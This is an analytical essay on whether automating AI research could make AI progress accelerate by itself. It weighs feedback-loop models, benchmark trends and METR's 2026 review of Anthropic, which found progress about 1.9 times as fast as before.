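All of this holds compute fixed. In reality, more capable models earn more money, which buys chips for training, experiments and agents. Cunningham and colleagues derive a wider condition for this case, in which the strengths of three loops must add up to more than 1:

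- better algorithms improve AI, which finds better algorithms
- better AI earns revenue that pays for training compute and data, which improve AI directly
- better AI earns revenue that pays for experiments and agents, which find better algorithms

The paper does not yet calibrate this condition, but it contains enough numbers for a crude estimate. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If capabilities rise by 17 points a year, each point corresponds to about 6.5% more revenue. If a company's chip purchases rise in proportion to its revenue, the loop through training compute has a strength of about 0.42, even without counting data. With two-thirds of research spending going to compute, the loop through experiments and agents has a strength of about 0.28.

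Adding the 0.56 from the software loop gives a total of about 1.3. With a twofold uplift instead of a fourfold one, the total is 0.99. AI progress could therefore be close to the wider threshold even though the software loop is far below its own.

These totals are probably too high because they count all revenue growth as a result of improved capability, although some of it came from new customers for models that already existed. Companies also buy most of their chips with investors' money, so purchases depend on expectations as well as sales. The condition shows only whether growth speeds up, not how quickly. A software improvement can be used in the next experiment within days, whereas a new chip factory or data centre takes years to build.

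Across the economy, the loop through revenue is still very weak. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. A single AI company can grow quickly for a while by taking a larger share of other firms' spending, but its budget cannot keep tripling for long if the economy does not grow too. Local opposition to data centres also slows the loop. It led developers to cancel at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

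In *GATE* (2025), a simulation model from Epoch AI, economic output funds chips, chip factories, and research on hardware and software. This investment lets AI automate more tasks, which raises output. Expanding quickly costs extra, as it does in reality. The standard version assumes an investor with perfect foresight. In an optional version, investors are uncertain how much compute is needed to automate tasks, which Epoch expects to lead to more moderate investment.

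### Research in other fields

AI can also do research on chips, and better chips help every kind of AI research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors that help one another. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the technological loops between sectors and the economic loop through investment are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

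Progress in two sectors can accelerate together even if it would fade in each alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.8% and chip progress by 0.3%, while a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip progress by 0.8% and software progress by 0.3%. Alone, each sector's 0.8 is below the threshold of 1. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 0.8% + 0.3% = 1.1%, so growth accelerates in both.

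In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. Infinite growth is impossible, so the result is best read as a prediction of very fast growth well before then. Tasks that resist automation do not prevent this growth if AI takes over the other tasks fast enough.

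Jones and Tonetti's fastest simulation, by contrast, reaches infinite incomes only around 2060. Davidson and colleagues start with software research already fully automated, while Jones and Tonetti let automation spread at historical rates. The six-year forecast therefore depends on software research being fully automated, and much of the disagreement is about when that will happen.

The slower loops may be the more reliable ones. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, compared with 65% for the loop through better chip technology and 80% for the loop through producing more chips. These are judgements rather than calculations, but the order makes sense because the return to research in chips has been about 5, far above most estimates for software, and producing more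 chips hardly depends on new ideas. If AI and robots did all the work, a factory that could build another factory would be enough. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives the economic version of this condition, that each dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

### How long a tenfold acceleration would take

Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could be more than ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation. The first doubling of efficiency would take 4.5 months and each later one 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings would fit in that time.

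This result depends on the doubtful λ of 1.40 from Ho and Whitfill's data. With a lower λ, the same *r* leads to much slower acceleration. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| λ | *r* | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Gain in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 17 months | About 370-fold |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 23 months | About 3,300-fold |
| 0.6 | 1.39 | 3 years | About a millionfold |
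| 0.6 | 1.2 | 5 years | Ten billionfold |

The last column matters as much as the times, because *r* would have to stay above 1 throughout. Software might plausibly become a few hundred times as efficient before it nears a limit. A millionfold improvement is a much stronger assumption, and in the last row the acceleration could easily stall before the pace rises tenfold.

The calculation by Chan and colleagues leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. It ignores any shortage of compute for experiments, so it overestimates the acceleration. It also starts from today's pace of progress, although automation would immediately enlarge the research workforce, which pulls the estimate down.

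They estimate the size of that workforce from OpenAI's computing capacity, which could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In tests of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for a tenfold error in either direction. Running them all would leave no capacity for customers, and they would be as good as top human researchers only if expert-level AI cost no more to run than current models. But even a fraction of the lowest estimate would be several hundred times as many researchers as a leading company employs.

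### A burst without lasting acceleration

A jump of this size could compress years of progress into one even if *r* is below 1. The example below assumes that automation suddenly gives a company a thousand times as much research labour, that chips stay fixed from then on, and that λ is 0.6. It measures progress in years at today's pace.

| *r* | What research effort consists of | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
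|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Labour only | 7.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | One-third labour, two-thirds experiments | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1.2 | Labour only | Infinite after a month | – | – |
| 1.2 | One-third labour, two-thirds experiments | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

With *r* at 0.7 and no need for experiments, the company makes about seven years of progress in the first year. Progress then slows, and by the third year it is slower than today, because the supply of chips has stopped growing. This would not count as self-sustaining acceleration, but society would still have to deal with the changes from the first year.

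If experiments make up two-thirds of research effort, a thousand times as much labour raises total effort only tenfold. The first year then brings one and a half to two years of progress, and the loop fades whether *r* is 0.7 or 1.2. In this example, the need for experiments therefore matters more for the first few years after automation than whether *r* is above or below 1. The infinite value shows how unreliable the formula is after a large jump.

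The thousandfold jump is also an extreme case. If AI takes over research gradually, the same total gain would spread over several years, so progress in each year would be slower.

### Where the forecasts disagree

In a report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson expect that the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, even on fixed compute. That fits the rows in which labour is the only input to research, but it is hard to reconcile with the others. Anyone who expects progress this fast therefore has to believe that AI researchers will need far fewer experiments or learn far more from each one.

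Davidson and Houlden's range for the return to research, 0.4 to 3.6, covers almost every outcome. At 0.4, the loop soon fades. At 3.6, with λ at 0.6 and no shortage of compute, progress would become ten times as fast in about 16 months, even without an initial jump.

Superhuman research judgement, which the AI Futures Project emphasises, affects the forecast by changing how much each improvement adds to the workforce. The simple model assumes that doubling training efficiency is worth doubling the number of AI researchers. This matches the lower estimate, in which an ECI point is worth 15% more inference compute. At the upper estimate of 30%, doubling efficiency is worth nearly quadrupling the number of researchers. Fully automated research would then accelerate if *r* were above about 0.5, rather than 1, as long as it needed no extra experiments.

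Tadepalli's simulation, in which 49% of draws led to self-sustaining acceleration, is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' loop strength of 0.56. They estimate how strong the loop has been so far, while he asks whether growth would keep accelerating in the long run as AI takes over more tasks. A loop could be too weak today and still pass the threshold later, because AI's contribution to research grows as people do less of the work.

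Forecasters have mostly been more cautious than the models. In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting competitions, gave 8%. This is a demanding test because effective compute includes physical chips as well as better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency now grows threefold a year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, algorithms would have to improve almost six times as fast for the combined rate to triple without faster growth in training compute.

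In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. He made this prediction nine months after the other forecast, when coding agents had improved a great deal, and he was predicting automation rather than the speed of progress. Both forecasts could therefore be right. If an AI system built its successor without help, but had a fixed stock of chips and spent most of its time waiting for experiments, progress might still be less than twice as fast as today.

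## Whether capability growth has already sped up

AI capabilities have grown faster since 2024 than before, but that acceleration began before AI did much research. It is less clear whether automated research has since caused a second acceleration. Public test scores show no obvious further speedup, while Anthropic's unpublished scores suggest that its progress has been roughly twice as fast since October 2025.

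### The public record

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. It also finds that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. A more recent Epoch AI analysis finds that the best reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

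Estimates of how quickly the time horizon doubles depend on the period measured. METR's original estimate was seven months for the years since 2019, and its data since 2023 give 131 days. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent pace at about 3.5 months. These doubling times correspond to growth of about threefold, sevenfold and elevenfold a year. They don't establish that growth keeps getting faster, because a single speed-up in 2024 would also produce shorter doubling times for periods that start later, which include less of the slow growth.

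Since 2024, the public index has stayed close to a straight line. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 162.5, about half a point above Epoch's trend. By mid-August, no newer public model had beaten that score, and the trend had reached 164.5, two points higher. Fable 5's score was still within the range of 161 to 170 that Epoch's method gave for the next record.

### Where the tests run out

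The time horizon can't show whether growth sped up again in 2026. METR estimated that Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours. Anthropic quotes METR as saying this was the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks, so METR couldn't tell whether a better model's horizon was 20 hours or 200.

Earlier measurements also depend on few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, leading models in 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of these tasks are public, so a company that trained its models on similar work could unintentionally raise their measured horizons.

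Other tests have also become too easy to measure further progress. Success rates on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce published research from its code and data, went from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. The Epoch index avoids this problem by adding harder benchmarks, but its scores are still imprecise. The 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 is more than six points wide, equivalent to nearly half a year of progress.

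### Why progress sped up in 2024

Research automation is an unlikely cause of the 2024 acceleration, since even by February 2025 studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points to reasoning models instead. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four capability measures and tested how well they predicted the next six months. For three of the measures (the Epoch index, METR's horizon and a combined mathematics score), the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

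Several accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the data do not rule out growth that keeps speeding up. The data also do not isolate the effect of reasoning, because over the same few months developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning and let models use more compute for each answer. Epoch estimates that the break came in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which suggests that the date is imprecise or that something else had already begun to speed up progress.

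The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in training. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that did show acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics problems, where a program can check answers, so other skills may have improved more slowly.

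Data on training compute are only partly useful for finding the cause of any speedup. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses them to separate the effect of chips from the effect of better methods, but the result would be the same whether people or AI agents had found those methods.

### Could the faster growth end?

If reasoning training caused the faster growth, progress could slow once developers have exhausted that method. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, modelled METR's horizon as

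horizon = constant × B × (1 + g × R)

B is the ability of the base model, R is the quality of its reasoning, and g determines how much reasoning adds. B and R follow S-curves, which accelerate up to a midpoint and then level off. Using 15 leading models released up to November 2025, Ge and colleagues estimated that B passed its midpoint in November 2024 and that R would pass its own in June 2026.

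An S-curve of this kind reaches half its final height at its midpoint. After June 2026, neither B nor the term in brackets could double again, so the horizon could rise less than fourfold in total. A larger rise would require another breakthrough with its own S-curve.

They also fitted a single S-curve, with its midpoint in June 2025. Since the best models then had horizons of at most about four hours, that curve implies a ceiling of about eight hours, which Mythos Preview has already exceeded. The version with two curves could still be right, but METR would need longer tasks to test it. Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

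In their model, a long exponential trend can consist of several breakthroughs, each arriving as the gains from an earlier one fade. Automated research could then matter a great deal without speeding up the trend, by bringing the next breakthrough just early enough to keep growth steady.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a second acceleration comes from a review METR carried out at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had access to data on training and compute, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

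The report, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true value were 1.3 or 3, given other sources of error.

Anthropic's own estimates of the acceleration had also been rising, from at least 1.5-fold in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, to about 1.7-fold in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

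METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the simplest explanation other than AI. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the total speedup is 1.9 times and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Whether this is a twofold acceleration therefore depends on whether the test counts the total speedup or only AI's contribution. The total is close to 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, the total would have to be 2.25 for AI alone to double the pace, and 2.25 is within METR's confidence interval. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy.

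In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a separate analysis comparing the company's progress with its policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

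### How much weight METR's result can bear

The 80% figure is harder to check than the 1.9 figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement about the cause. McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to protect commercial secrets and avoid showing other developers how to go faster.

The public evidence about what caused the acceleration is much weaker. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence. A twelvefold productivity gain would also be hard to reconcile with a twofold acceleration unless most of the gain did not translate into faster model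 improvement.

METR gives two reasons why even the 1.9 figure could overstate the change. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. But the figure could understate future changes if Anthropic automates more of its research.

Staff told METR that AI mostly helped people with their research and made few fully autonomous contributions. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating it.

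### Do public scores agree?

The table gives a rough comparison of average gains in index points per year, based on Epoch's published scores and starting with Claude 3 Opus, the best public model in February 2024. Because no model beat Claude Fable 5 that summer, the last two columns use the same final score but different end dates.

| | February 2024 to autumn 2025 | Autumn 2025 to 9 June 2026 | Autumn 2025 to 1 September 2026 |
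|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best public model | 13 | 22 | 17 |
| Best public model from any company | 15 | 18 | 14 |

Capability growth in Anthropic's public models sped up by a factor of about 1.7 or 1.3, depending on the end date. Across the industry, growth was either slightly faster or slightly slower than before. Part of Anthropic's speedup was catching up, since its best model was more than three points behind OpenAI's in autumn 2025 and had taken the lead by June.

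But the public scores don't include the newest models. Anthropic finished training three of the models METR examined between July and October and had not released them by the time of the report. If companies keep their best models internal for longer than they used to, public scores will understate recent progress. A fair test would date each model by the end of its training and also need internal scores from OpenAI and Google.

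### The sceptical reading

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI helps improve AI but estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If the threshold is 1, the loop's current strength would be 0.1 to 0.2. That is well below the 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues' numbers imply and close to the lowest values in the previous section. Naam wrote in September, before METR published its findings.

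According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam sees no sign that progress is speeding up and expects diminishing returns to make each further gain require far more compute and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that returns are diminishing but think progress has sped up. In their analysis, each unit of progress has become more expensive, and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

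Naam's argument about the loop could hold even if he is wrong about the recent pace. METR's figure of 1.9 is an average over about a year, so it could reflect a lasting but constant speed-up, a burst that fades, or the beginning of self-sustaining acceleration. To tell these apart, METR would have to measure the pace over several later periods and see whether it kept rising. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review.

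A single strong model is even weaker evidence that progress has sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Benjamin Todd asked whether Mythos marked a break from the trend. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

### One steady trend, two explanations

AI may be contributing a lot even if the public trend is exactly straight. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be supplying part of the extra research effort needed to maintain the pace. The example below uses the growth equation from earlier, with *r* at 0.7 and algorithmic efficiency doubling every year.

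| | AI adds nothing | AI offsets growing difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in effort from people and chips | 2.7-fold | 2-fold |
| Further yearly growth from better AI | None | 1.35-fold |
| Observed growth in efficiency | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| Eventual growth if AI's help stopped increasing | 2-fold | 1.6-fold |

An analyst could not distinguish these cases using the efficiency trend alone. Data on staff and experiment compute would help, because in the second case staff and compute grow too slowly to explain the trend. But published estimates of growth in research effort differ from one another by more than the 1.35-fold contribution from AI in this example, so companies would have to release much better figures.

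As a second check, companies could log how many experiments and how much staff time each confirmed improvement takes, to see whether ideas are getting harder to find.

Comparing companies might also help, because if automation drives progress, companies with the best internal models should progress faster than similar companies with weaker ones, after allowing for differences in staff and chips. But the comparison would miss gains that spread between companies. If rivals quickly copy each other's methods, the loop could be strong across the industry even when it looks weak inside each company.

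Todd suggests watching the price of compute, which should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips. Better algorithms make each chip more useful, so companies will pay more for it. But growing demand from customers would also raise the price, so no one can tell from prices alone that AI is speeding up research.

The most direct data would track how much each model contributes to developing the next. Trials that give some teams a newer model than others would measure the first step, how much more research a better model produces. A company would also have to record how much of the extra research improved the next model, and how long the cycle took. Benchmark trends are a less direct measure, because feedback can strengthen before the trend changes, and a larger budget can change the trend even while feedback is weak. Anthropic's three internal models from July to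 October would be a good place to start, since they followed one another within months.
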